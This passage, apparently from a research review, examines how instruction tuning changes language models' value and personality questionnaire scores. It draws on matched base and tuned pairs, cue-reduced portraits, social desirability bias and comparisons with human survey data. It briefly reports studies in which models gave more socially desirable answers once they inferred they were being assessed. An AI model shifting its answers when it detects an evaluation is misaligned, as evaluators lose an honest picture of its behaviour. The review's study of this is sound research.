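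The correlation of .73 for Qwen-72B suggests that this base model had a definite order of values, which counts against the idea that base models in general have none. However, Kovač and colleagues compared topics within one shuffle of the answer options at a time. If each item had its own option order, and that order stayed the same across topics, a model that chose by position would produce the same meaningless profile for each topic and look stable.

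A further experiment suggests that at least one tuned model returns to a default profile. Kovač and colleagues told Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct to play characters from Tolkien's novels. As the conversations grew from 3 messages to 43, the correlation in how the characters ranked against each other on a value fell from .42 to .15, because the characters drifted towards similar profiles. The researchers suspect that instruction tuning caused the drift, since it is biased towards producing assistants. They ran this test on only one model and did not include its base version, so the cause remains a guess.

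### Differences other than tuning

Comparisons across model families can't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the developer's other choices about data and training. Those choices can evidently matter more than whether a model has been tuned. Qwen-72B, a base model, shows more stable values than Llama-2-70B-chat, but within the Llama 2 family, the evidence suggests that the tuned models are more stable than the base models.

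Model size also confounds these comparisons. Ye and colleagues note that most research tests fine-tuned models because those are what the public uses, and the base models that are included are often small. In ValueLex, six of the seven pretrained models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, while the aligned group included GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Biedma and colleagues also found that larger models scored higher on Competence, so some of the apparent effect of tuning on that value could be due to size.

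An effect of instruction tuning can also be mistaken for an effect of size. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2023) describes PaLM 62B as the smallest model that Serapio-García and colleagues tested, and attributes its unreliable personality scores to its size. But Flan-PaLM 8B was much smaller and gave more reliable scores. Unlike the Flan models, PaLM 62B had not been instruction-tuned.

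The larger Qwen models kept their value order better, but they had also trained on more text, from 2.2 trillion tokens for the smallest to 3 trillion for the largest, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of data. A matched pair avoids these problems, but its results may not apply to other ways of tuning the same model. Kovač and colleagues found a large gap in stability between two instruction-tuned versions of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model.

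Bodroža and colleagues conclude from earlier personality studies that newer and larger models tend to give more socially desirable answers. Developers changed their data, model sizes and tuning methods over the same years, so the trend can't be attributed to any one of these changes and doesn't establish that alignment makes models more virtuous. Newer models may also be better at recognising a test. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) reviews research in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models gave more desirable answers once they had seen enough items to infer that they were being assessed. According to *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), studies often report profiles without measuring this tendency.

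The prompt can affect scores as much as any of these factors. Miotto and colleagues lowered GPT-3's power score by 2.4 points by including its earlier answers in the prompt. If one study asks a base model each item separately and another gives a chat model the whole questionnaire in one conversation, a difference of that size between the models' power scores could be due entirely to the prompts, not to training.

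## Matched base and instruction-tuned models answering the PVQ

Matched pairs avoid most of the problems of comparing different model families. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave the 40-item PVQ to four matched pairs in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, the current version of the paper that supplied the constrained scores discussed earlier. Two pairs come from Alibaba (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B) and two from Google (Gemma3-4B and Gemma3-27B). The number before the first "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The researchers gave both models in a pair the same plain prompts and averaged the scores over both orders of the answer options.

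### Scores and rankings before and after tuning

The table gives the change in two raw scores from the base to the tuned checkpoint, the rank correlation between the two checkpoints' value scores, and each checkpoint's eta-squared, which measures profile differentiation.

| Pair | Benevolence | Universalism | Rank correlation | Eta-squared, base | Eta-squared, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.003 | −0.09 | .87 | .485 | .642 |
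| Gemma3-4B | +2.22 | +2.14 | .15 | .194 | .523 |
| Gemma3-27B | +1.06 | +0.83 | .88 | .490 | .748 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +1.05 | +1.06 | .85 | .499 | .540 |
| Mean | +1.08 | +0.98 | | .417 | .613 |

Both scores rose by about one point in Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, close to the average rise. In Gemma3-4B they rose by more than two points on the 1-to-6 scale, and in Qwen2.5-7B they hardly changed. Without Gemma3-4B, the average rises would be 0.70 and 0.60.

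These changes are in raw ratings, although Song and colleagues centre their scores in a separate analysis of persona prompts. Without centring, a general rise in ratings would look like a prosocial change, and the results of Meyer and colleagues make such a rise a realistic worry. Song and colleagues also report no change for power, so half of the prosocial profile is missing.

These scores can also rise without a change in the model's most likely answer. The PVQ-40 has four benevolence portraits, and each was scored in two option orders. If the researchers had taken the most likely option each time, any change in the average would be a multiple of an eighth of a point. A change of 0.003 is only possible with expected scores. Suppose a base model gives "5" a probability of 40% and each of the other five options 12%. Its expected score is 3.92. If tuning raises the probability of "5" to 90%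 and lowers each of the others to 2%, the expected score becomes 4.82. The score rises by 0.9 points, about as much as in two of the pairs, although "5" was the most likely answer both before and after tuning.

The missing power scores would help distinguish these possibilities. A general habit of agreeing would raise them, while greater decisiveness would lower them if the base model already leaned towards rejecting the power portraits.

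The paper's main experiment does show how power scored after tuning. In that experiment, the tuned checkpoints used their chat templates and answered by writing a phrase such as "Like me". The scores in the last three columns below are centred on each model's average over the ten values.

| Tuned checkpoint | Average rating | Benevolence | Universalism | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 | +0.4 | +1.0 | −0.7 |
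| Gemma3-4B | 4.0 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 4.2 | +0.8 | +1.4 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −2.1 |

Power scored lowest in all four models, but they otherwise used the scale very differently. Qwen2.5-7B rated nearly every portrait as unlike itself. Universalism was its highest score and power its lowest, but its raw universalism score (2.67) was still lower than Gemma3-4B's raw power score (3.00). Qwen2.5-7B could therefore have moved towards the prosocial profile despite its near-zero changes in the first table, if its other scores fell while benevolence and universalism stayed the same. By contrast, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave five values, including achievement and hedonism, the maximum score of 6, which left universalism slightly below the model's average.

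The earlier comparison of scoring methods showed that written ratings are only a rough guide to constrained scores for these two Qwen models. The two methods agree closely for Gemma3-27B, so its tuned checkpoint almost certainly ranked power at or near the bottom under constrained scoring too.

### Creation, amplification or redirection in each pair

In three of the four pairs, the base model already had an order of values and tuning largely kept it, which doesn't fit the creation account. These base models had eta-squared values of about .49, compared with .231 expected by chance. When Song and colleagues shuffled the value labels on chat models' profiles, eta-squared values of .463 and .506 gave p = .013 and p = .008, so the three base profiles would probably pass the same test. The base and tuned rankings in each pair also correlated at .85 or more, which would happen less than one time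 in 200 with unrelated rankings of ten values.

Amplification also requires the gaps between values to widen, and the evidence for that varies by model. It is strongest for Gemma3-27B. In the base model, the value a portrait targets explained about as much of the variation in scores as all other factors combined. After tuning, it explained three times as much as the other factors combined, and scores for benevolence and universalism rose by about a point.

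The evidence for amplification is weaker for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both prosocial scores rose by a point, but eta-squared rose by only .040, less than the change of about .09 that randomly shuffling the labels typically produces. This is roughly what would happen if tuning had made the model rate everything higher, and its written ratings, which averaged 5.3, also suggest this. In Qwen2.5-7B, eta-squared rose by .157, but the raw prosocial scores did not rise. That could be amplification if the scores for other values fell.

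A higher eta-squared doesn't establish that the gaps between values widened, because eta-squared also rises when portraits of the same value receive more similar scores, even if those gaps stay the same. Showing directly that the gaps widened would require each checkpoint's ten value scores in rating points, or at least the difference between the highest and lowest.

A high rank correlation can also hide a large change in one value's rank. Suppose one value drops from sixth place to tenth and the four values below it each move up one place. The correlation between the old and new rankings is still .88. So power could have been a middling value in the base version of Gemma3-27B and fallen to the bottom during tuning. That change would be important for a question about the prosocial profile, but the overall correlation would barely reflect it.

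Tuning seems to have created Gemma3-4B's values. The base model's eta-squared of .194 is below the chance level, and its ranking has almost no relation to the tuned model's (.15). But a flat base profile alone can't show that tuning created the values. The next experiment provides evidence from outside the original questionnaire.

The sample is also small and rather uniform, with four pairs from two developers. What Song and colleagues call instruction tuning also includes any preference training the released checkpoints had.

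### Portraits with less obvious wording

Most PVQ portraits make it fairly clear which value they target. One benevolence portrait describes someone who thinks it very important to help the people around them and wants to care for their well-being. Song and colleagues rewrote it to describe the person friends phone first when they are moving house or stranded at an airport. They replaced the general statements in all 40 portraits with concrete behaviour. They call the results "cue-reduced" because a portrait must keep some trace of its value to measure it.

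All four pairs answered both versions. The figures are eta-squared:

| Pair | Original, base | Original, tuned | Cue-reduced, base | Cue-reduced, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | .485 | .642 | .476 | .367 |
| Gemma3-4B | .194 | .523 | .457 | .546 |
| Gemma3-27B | .490 | .748 | .463 | .449 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | .499 | .540 | .417 | .425 |
| Mean | .417 | .613 | .453 | .447 |

Tuning raised profile differentiation in every pair on the original portraits, but average differentiation hardly changed on the cue-reduced ones. The effect of tuning was smaller with the cue-reduced wording in all four pairs, though the difference was tiny in Qwen3-30B-A3B. If the wording made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to show a smaller or a larger effect, and the chance that all four would show a smaller effect, as predicted, would be 1 in 16. This gives p = .0625, the lowest value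 that four pairs can produce, so the test could not have reached the usual .05 threshold.

Three of the base models separated the values nearly as well on the cue-reduced portraits as on the original ones. Portraits of the same value often share words, and a base model might have given them similar scores for that reason alone. That explanation now looks less likely, because the cue-reduced portraits lack most of the shared words.

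Gemma3-4B's base model showed no structure on the original portraits but reached .457 on the cue-reduced ones, so it could apparently tell the values apart when the portraits described concrete behaviour. This counts against the simplest version of creation, in which pretraining left nothing for tuning to build on. Song and colleagues don't report how the base model ordered the values on the cue-reduced portraits. If the order resembled the tuned model's, this pair is another case of amplification. If it didn't, tuning redirected the model's values.

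Song and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthens value-specific answers when the value is easy to recognise. A sentence encoder, a program that compares texts by meaning, matched 31 of the 40 original portraits to the right value but only 17 of the cue-reduced ones. The new wording had much less effect on eight chat models asked whether a portrait measured a given value. Their F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell only from .70 to .63. It is odd that such a small loss of recognition would eliminate the whole effect of tuning.

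The concrete details in the new portraits may partly explain the result. One new universalism portrait describes a person who sorts recycling and cycles instead of driving, and another describes someone who sits down next to a person with opposing views and asks questions. The second behaviour is more plausible for a chat model. If tuning trains a model to describe itself as an AI without a body or a household, the tuned model may score these two portraits far apart, while the base model, which has no such self-description, scores them similarly. Eta-squared would then fall in the tuned model even if it identified universalism in both portraits. Song and colleagues checked the new portraits with software, not human respondents, so it is unclear whether people would give the two versions the same scores.

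Results from the Big Five, the standard five-trait model of personality, cast further doubt on the idea that tuning mainly taught models to spot what a question measures and answer accordingly. Chat models recognised the target of Big Five items more easily than that of PVQ items (.83 against .69), so such training should have sharpened their personality profiles too. Instead, average eta-squared fell from .379 to .361, with a large rise in Gemma3-27B and an even larger fall in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Tuning's effect on the value profiles therefore did not extend consistently to questionnaires with obvious wording.

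### Probabilities of realistic replies

Song and colleagues also looked for the same changes in how models reply to people. They used the Value Portrait benchmark, which has 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and requests for advice. In one, someone can't decide whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. Each query has five possible replies. During the benchmark's development, 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking and filled in a short PVQ. A reply counts towards benevolence, for example, if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least .30 with people's benevolence scores.

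The researchers calculated how likely each model was to write each reply word for word, then averaged the log probabilities over the replies that count towards a value. The models only had to assign probabilities to text, not rate anything, so a base model can do this task as easily as a tuned one.

The researchers compared the changes in benevolence, universalism and the personality trait agreeableness across the four pairs, for 12 comparisons in total. Questionnaire scores rose in 11. Scores based on replies rose in 7 and fell in 5, with an average change of zero. Taken at face value, tuning made the models describe themselves as kinder without making them more likely to give kind replies.

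The two counts aren't quite comparable, though. The questionnaire changes are in raw points, so a general rise in ratings counts as a prosocial change. The reply scores are standardised, which removes any general rise or fall. Some of the 11 rises might disappear if the questionnaire scores were standardised too.

In a second comparison using all ten values, Song and colleagues standardised each pair's base and tuned profiles and subtracted one from the other to get a pattern of change. They compared these patterns by their cosine, which is 1 if two patterns point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For replies, the patterns were similar across the four pairs, with an average cosine of .78. Within each pair, however, the change in replies was unrelated to the change in questionnaire scores, with cosines ranging from −.30 to +.14 and averaging −.10.

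This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because standardising removes amplification. In the earlier example with three values, scores of +0.3, +0.2 and −0.5 became +0.9, +0.6 and −1.5. Dividing each profile by its own spread makes the two identical, so the measured change is zero. If tuning mostly amplified an existing order, as it may have done in three of the pairs, the pattern of change left in the questionnaire scores would be mostly noise. Cosines between random patterns over ten values vary around zero by about a third, and all four observed cosines fall within that range. Only Gemma3-4B's questionnaire profile changed its order substantially, and its cosine was −.09.

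In all eight chat models in the main experiment, grouping replies by the value they count towards explained no more of the variation in their probabilities than grouping them at random. Grouping by value did explain some of the variation in human ratings of the same replies, so the benchmark contains information about values that the models' probabilities don't reflect. If so, it is hard to say what a model's "benevolence score" on this measure means.

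Reply length may affect the results, because a long reply has a lower total probability than a short one, whatever it expresses. When Song and colleagues averaged over tokens to reduce this effect, the mean correlation between the chat models' reply-based and PVQ-40 rankings fell from .31 to −.04. Length or style might also explain why the reply-based results changed in similar ways in all four pairs. Every model scored the same fixed texts, so if tuning generally makes chatty or cautious wording more likely, values whose replies are worded that way would gain in every pair.

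In the benchmark, the average correlation between the questionnaire and reply rankings was .318 for the base models and .339 after tuning. The correlation rose in two pairs and fell in the other two, including a drop from .67 to .21 in Gemma3-27B, the pair with the best evidence of amplification. A sharper questionnaire profile therefore did not better predict which replies a model favoured.

### Social desirability or a change in values

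Song and colleagues suggest that chat models recognise what a questionnaire measures and give the answers that sound best or that their training favours. When people do this, psychologists call it social desirability bias. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found strong signs of it in language models in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied how many questions they put in each prompt, starting a new session for every batch.

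When asked one question at a time, GPT-4 scored 3.64 out of 5 on agreeableness and 2.87 on neuroticism. When asked 20 at a time, it scored 4.41 and 2.02. Across the five traits, its scores moved an average of 0.82 points in the desirable direction, or 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source of five questions as a personality survey with over 90% accuracy. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect as showing it five questions at once.

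A tendency to agree could explain part of this result, since most of the traits are desirable and many of the items describe them positively. When Salecha and colleagues reversed all the items, so that agreeing gave a less desirable score, the shift fell by about half. Paraphrasing the items made no difference. This is consistent with the cue-reduction experiment, because Song and colleagues replaced general statements about the person with specific behaviour, whereas a paraphrase keeps them general.

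It is less clear how far this bias explains the changes in the matched pairs. Salecha and colleagues tested no base models and left the effect of preference training for future work, but their results don't suggest a simple effect. When the number of questions rose from one to ten, Llama 2 Chat, which had preference training, shifted by 0.12 points, the least of any model, while Llama 3 shifted by 0.67. The bias also grew with the number of questions, so it may be weaker with Song and colleagues' prompts, which show one portrait at a time. A model may still recognise the PVQ from a single portrait, though, because the questionnaire's instructions and question are distinctive and widely reprinted.

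Other matched pairs show changes in the same direction. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to six base models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families and to their tuned versions. The tuned models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. These changes would be expected whether training taught the models to give socially desirable answers or actually made them more cooperative.

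A better test would make the desirable answer harder to pick out. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* did this for personality tests by having models choose between two statements that sound equally good. Nine chat models played 50 invented people, first answering honestly and then trying to make the best possible impression. With ordinary rating scales, trying to impress significantly shifted scores on all five traits in all nine models. With the paired statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. Giving similar pairs of portraits to a base model and its tuned checkpoint would show whether tuning still increases the preference for benevolence when the alternative is equally attractive.

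Such a test would be harder to build for values than for personality. Power portraits describe wanting to be rich or to give orders, and a version that sounded as appealing as helping one's friends might no longer describe power. Controlling for desirability could also remove part of what the PVQ is meant to measure. Desirability biases a personality test, because how anxious someone is differs from how anxious they would like to seem. But Schwartz defines values as desirable goals, so thinking that kindness is a good thing to care about is already part of valuing it. If tuning makes a model endorse kindness more firmly as an ideal, its values have changed in the sense that the PVQ measures, even if the model learned that ideal as part of learning to sound like a good assistant.

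The disagreement is then about whether the endorsement affects the model's other behaviour. Han and colleagues found little sign that it does for personality. They compared 12 tuned models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour in tasks on risk-taking, bias, honesty and giving in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model matched the human direction 82% of the time.

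Several of the same researchers later questioned how much such results prove. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that broad traits predict specific behaviour only weakly even in people, and that earlier tests put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations with little shared context. The paper uses a different kind of questionnaire, which asks about the intention to do one specific thing.

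The same objection applies to the reply experiment. It compares ratings of very general portraits with the probabilities of fixed replies to unrelated queries, so it could easily miss a real change in values. Its null result is therefore weak evidence that tuning changed only the models' self-descriptions. But these four pairs also provide no positive evidence that the models' values changed in a way that affects their replies. They support only the narrower conclusion that, in three of the pairs, the base model already had much of the tuned model's order of values, and tuning made that order clearer mainly when the portraits stated the value openly.

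## Response spread and closeness to human respondents

Tuning can preserve a base model's order of values but still make its answers less varied or less like people's. Researchers have tested for both effects, mostly with opinion surveys instead of the PVQ. Their findings on each effect depend on what they measured, although the results are often summarised as "base models are more diverse and more human-like".

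### Four meanings of spread

Studies of models' values use words such as "spread", "variance" and "diversity" for at least four quantities:

| Quantity | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Response spread | One model's answers over repeated samples or prompts |
| Profile differentiation | One respondent's scores on different values |
| Differences between models | The profiles of separate models |
| Differences between people | The profiles of separate human respondents |

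A model can score high on one of these measures and low on another. *Value Portrait* (2025), which introduced the benchmark of realistic replies, tested 44 models at a temperature of 0, which left almost no response spread. Larger models in a family still had higher profile differentiation than smaller ones. Most of the 44 profiles were similar to one another.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about which chatbot responses they preferred, and gave the same prompts to 21 models. People's preferences varied widely, even within the United States, but all 21 models leaned towards secular values over religious and traditional ones, and towards personal autonomy over economic and physical security.

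Comparing a model's response spread with the differences between people is harder to justify, because it treats each answer from one model as if it came from a different person. That makes sense if the model is meant to simulate a population, but a single person who gave different values each time would seem confused rather than diverse. The position habits described earlier can also be mistaken for a range of opinions.

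### Matching the average and matching the distribution

A model's scores can be close to a group's average without being close to any individual's scores. Suppose half of a group scores 5 on tradition and 2 on stimulation, and the other half scores the reverse. The group averages 3.5 on both values. A model that answers mid-scale to everything matches that average exactly, but its straight-line distance from every person in the group is 2.1 points. A model that copied one person's scores would be 2.1 points from the average, so it would rank lower if models were judged by their distance from the average.

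The PVQ figures given earlier for people and GPT-4o-mini show the same effect. A model that rates every portrait 4 has a centred score of zero on all ten values, which puts it 1.90 points from the human medians. On this measure, that model is more human-like than GPT-4o-mini, which is 2.12 points away even though its ranking of the values has a correlation of 0.78 with the human ranking.

Comparing whole distributions of answers reveals the mid-scale model's mismatch with people, since nobody in the group gave its answers. But distribution measures can also favour uninformative models. Suppose people's answers to a question split 50%, 30% and 20% over three options. A model that gives each option a third would need to move 17% of its probability to match them. A model that correctly identifies the most popular answer, but gives it 90% and the others 5% each, would need to move 40%. The second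 model scores worse because it exaggerates how popular that answer is.

### A comparison with 95,000 survey respondents

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models, 23 closed and 83 open, with about 95,000 people who took part in the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. They used 242 questions from the survey instead of the PVQ, on subjects such as religion, politics and work, and assigned each question to one or more of Schwartz's ten values. They asked each model every question against 625 backgrounds, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy. This came to about 150,000 queries per model.

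The researchers converted each answer to a number from 0 to 1 and combined the answers into a profile of ten value scores. Each person has one profile, but a model has many because its answers change with the background.

To compare a model's cloud with a country's, Zhang and colleagues used the 2-Wasserstein distance. It can be pictured as the smallest amount of movement needed to turn one cloud into the other. They assumed that both clouds have the bell shape of a normal distribution, in which case the squared distance splits into two parts. For a single value it is:

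distance² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

If people average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and a model averages 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the squared distance is 0.09 + 0.0225 = 0.1125. The difference in means contributes 0.09, or 80% of the total, and the difference in standard deviations contributes the rest. With ten values, the second term also depends on how the values vary together.

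The two most different national groups were 0.484 apart on this measure. Most models were farther than that from even their closest country, and on average 91.9% of the squared distance came from the shifted mean. Eleven of the 21 representative models also varied less than any national group.

The 91.9% figure would be high even for a model with no variety at all, so it does not show that models have nearly human variety around the wrong average. The paper puts the average distance between people at 0.527, which implies that the variances of people's ten scores add up to about 0.14. If a model always gave the same profile, at a distance of 0.984 from the human average (the mean for closed models), its average squared distance from individual people would be about 0.97 + 0.14 = 1.11. The shifted mean would account for 87% of that.

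The finding that 11 of the 21 models varied less than the most uniform national group has a different weakness. A model's variance comes from placing it in 625 situations, while a country's comes from asking different people without any added situation, so it is unclear how much a model should vary to count as human-like. The paper also states more generally that models vary less than any human group, but this fits only those 11 models.

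For a simpler comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured the straight-line distance from each model's average profile to the average of all the people:

| Group | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Between people | 0.527 |
| Open models | 0.752 |
| Closed models | 0.984 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was farthest away, at 1.505. Only two of the models listed, both small versions of Tencent's Hunyuan, were closer than 0.527. (The 12 closed models in the paper's table actually average 0.949, perhaps because the researchers added one of them after calculating the average.)

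Each model's distance is measured from the human average, but the paper describes 0.527 as the distance between two people. Two people picked at random are typically about 1.4 times as far apart as either is from the average. If that description is right, the table makes the models look less unusual than they are. The contrast between open and closed models may also have little to do with openness, because all ten open models in the table have 14 billion parameters or fewer.

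The closed models also show why the four kinds of spread need separate names. They were more alike as a group than the open models. Nine of the 12 closed models were closest to the same human type, one of five that the researchers found by clustering the survey respondents, compared with one of the ten open models. But the closed models varied more individually, with clouds that were wider on average (0.159 against 0.110).

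### What the survey scores measure

Five chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, assigned survey questions to values by majority vote. In the paper's example, all five assigned a question about how important friends are in one's life to stimulation and conformity, which belong to opposing groups in Schwartz's theory. Benevolence would be the obvious choice. Zhang and colleagues treat the unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence, but chatbots with similar training can make the same mistake.

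The human results suggest that the problem goes beyond one question. In this scoring, people rate universalism, power and conformity highest on average. On Schwartz's own questionnaires, power ranks last almost everywhere. Either people's values look very different in the World Values Survey, or these questions do not measure what Schwartz means by power.

GPT-4o-mini's scores are similarly contradictory. Its three highest values here are stimulation, hedonism and self-direction. When Hyland and colleagues gave it the PVQ, universalism and benevolence came first, and stimulation and hedonism were both below its average. This may be partly because the chatbots' scheme gives points for stimulation to a model that calls friends very important. Ye and colleagues use "construct equivalence" for the question of whether a trait means the same thing in a model as in a person. It is doubtful whether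 "power" or "stimulation" means the same thing in the two questionnaires, even for people.

The scoring formulas also do not centre the scores. One of the five human types, which covers 24.4% of respondents, scores low on all ten values, which could reflect a real absence of strong values or a cautious way of filling in surveys.

These problems affect the distances less than the value labels. If people and models were scored the same way, a large distance still shows that a model answers the survey differently from people, even if the ten value labels are wrong. But the scoring may have differed, since the paper prints a signed sum as the formula for models and an unsigned average for people. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that models differ from people in their survey answers, but poor evidence about the prosocial profile.

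### Base and tuned models in the same survey

Zhang and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In their plots for Bloom-7B, Llama2-7B and Llama3.1-8B, the tuned models' profiles are less spread out and their centre has moved. They report that the direction of this move depends on the developer. In their results, tuning moved early Llama models away from human respondents, with a smaller deviation in newer versions such as Llama3.1, and moved Qwen models almost directly towards human respondents.

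The distances in the paper's appendix do not support this account. They run from the centre of each model's cloud to the centre of the human one:

| Pair | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.02 | 3.84 |
| Llama2-13B | 1.62 | 1.78 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.26 | 4.87 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1.70 | 7.74 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 2.35 | 0.87 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.89 | 6.18 |
| Qwen, average of 18 pairs | 4.32 | 4.54 |

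Tuning hardly changed how close the early Llama 2 models were to human respondents, while Llama3.1-8B moved away from them much more than any other Llama model did. Among the Qwen pairs, nine moved closer and nine moved away. Qwen3-0.6B changed the most, from 2.41 to 10.60. Across both families, tuning brought the model closer to human respondents in 11 of 24 pairs, about as many as would be expected by chance.

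The conflict may come from the paper's use of angles to describe direction, since you can't tell from an angle alone whether a model ended up nearer to human respondents or farther away. The distances are not very trustworthy either, because they come from a two-dimensional map made with UMAP. UMAP is designed to keep similar profiles close together, but it doesn't keep longer distances to scale, so a model at a distance of 7.74 on the map isn't necessarily twice as far from people's values as one at 3.87. The 2-Wasserstein distance on the original ten scores would be a better test of the base and tuned pairs.

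The narrower spread of responses after tuning is also hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues do not report checking, for example by reversing the answer options, whether the base models' answers depended on the content of the questions. If a base model's choice of number shifts haphazardly whenever the background text changes, 625 backgrounds will produce a wide spread that does not reflect a variety of values. Tuning would then narrow the spread by making the model answer the question.

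The paper's introduction attributes the models' similar positions to alignment, while its discussion attributes them to pretraining, which forces a model to compress more text than it can memorise. The comparison of base and tuned models could help decide between these explanations, but only with a reliable measure of the base models' positions.

### Base models and the distribution of opinions

The idea that base models are closer to people than tuned models are comes largely from opinion surveys. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with those of Americans, using questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. The mismatch between the models and US demographic groups was about as large as the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. In GPT-3 and Jurassic, the two model families with both base and tuned versions, the tuned models matched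 the public less well than the base models.

Sorensen and colleagues' *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) extended the comparison to Llama, Llama 2, Gemma and newer GPT-3 models. The researchers used 741 questions from international opinion surveys and 120 personality items, and read the answers by constrained scoring. They measured the mismatch between model and human answers with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. On the opinion questions, every tuned model's answers were farther from those of people in the United States, Japan and Germany than its base model's answers were. The personality items gave the same result except for GPT-3, where the researchers were unsure whether they had a true base model.

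They also measured entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one answer and highest when it is spread evenly. Finally, they shuffled each model's probabilities among the answer options. Shuffling leaves the entropy unchanged but destroys any knowledge of which answers people prefer. Averaged over the five base and six tuned models, the figures for the opinion questions are:

| Measure | Base | Tuned | People (US) |
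|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from US answers | 0.39 | 0.49 | |
| Distance after shuffling | 0.48 | 0.61 | |
| Entropy | 1.28 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The base models' answers were spread more evenly than people's, while most tuned models' answers were more concentrated. On average, the base models' entropy was 0.29 above the human figure and the tuned models' was 0.29 below it, although one tuned model, Alpaca, was also above it. The base models were therefore no more human-like than the tuned models in the amount of spread alone.

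Using the real answers instead of the shuffled ones brought the base models about 0.10 closer to people and the tuned models about 0.12 closer. The base models were closer to people than the tuned models by 0.10 with the real answers and by 0.12 with the shuffled ones, so all of their advantage could come from the even spread of their probabilities. Sorensen and colleagues concluded more cautiously that entropy explains some of the similarity and that the rest needs further study.

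This mostly resolves the apparent conflict with Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options and were unlike those of any human group. A nearly even distribution can describe people poorly and still be closer to them than an overconfident one. Base models have no clear advantage in Zhang and colleagues' distances partly because those distances compare averages. A tuned model that always gave the average person's answer would do very well on them, but the Jensen–Shannon distance would penalise it for missing the variation in people's answers.

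### Predicting what individual people answer

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, repeated the distribution test with newer models (Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B). They used seven datasets, including international opinion questions, book ratings and random draws from an urn. The tuned model matched the target distribution less well in 20 of 21 comparisons. On the opinion questions, the mismatch (this time the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance) rose from 0.094 to 0.270 in Gemma and from 0.088 to 0.274 in Qwen, but only from 0.108 to 0.163 in Llama. Most tuned models also did worse on the urn draws, which don't involve values or opinions, so at least part of the narrowing is a general difficulty with giving varied answers.

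Before rescaling, the base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, so anyone using them as simulated respondents would get an unusable reply about half the time.

A more revealing experiment gave models some of one person's World Values Survey answers and asked them to predict the next one. Flat probabilities are of little help here, because the model has to use what it has learned about that person. The table shows how often the most likely answer was correct, and the calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy:

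| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 0.015 | 0.223 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 0.020 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 0.012 | 0.024 |

The base models were slightly more accurate in all three families, even though the researchers tried three prompt formats for each tuned model and kept the best. This is better evidence than the earlier distances that base models are human-like, because it depends on predicting particular people's answers correctly. The advantage is only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points, though. Tuning mostly didn't change the models' guesses, but it made Gemma and Qwen far too confident in them. If the same happens with the PVQ, a tuned model's narrow answers would be weak evidence that it can no longer represent people with other values.

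Sorensen and colleagues also showed that further training need not narrow a model's answers. They fine-tuned the base models on varied data from more than 40 sources, such as many people's answers to the same questions. The resulting models put over 90% of their probability on valid answers. They matched the target distributions better than the base models did in ten of 21 comparisons, equally well in ten and worse in one. Like instruction tuning, this was supervised fine-tuning, but the examples trained the model to predict a range of answers. The narrowing in ordinary chat models therefore depends on what developers train them to do.

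Some of the narrowing may be a matter of style. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) tested whether inserting a few words typical of an assistant, such as "Sure", makes a base model's continuations as predictable as a tuned model's. Its results suggest that tuning narrows the range of output partly by steering a model towards such openings, which leave even a base model with fewer likely continuations. This mechanism matters less for constrained scoring, where the model cannot write an opening. The paper found no training stage that consistently narrowed output most, because each stage's effect varied with the training recipe and model size.

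## Experiments that separate instruction tuning from preference training

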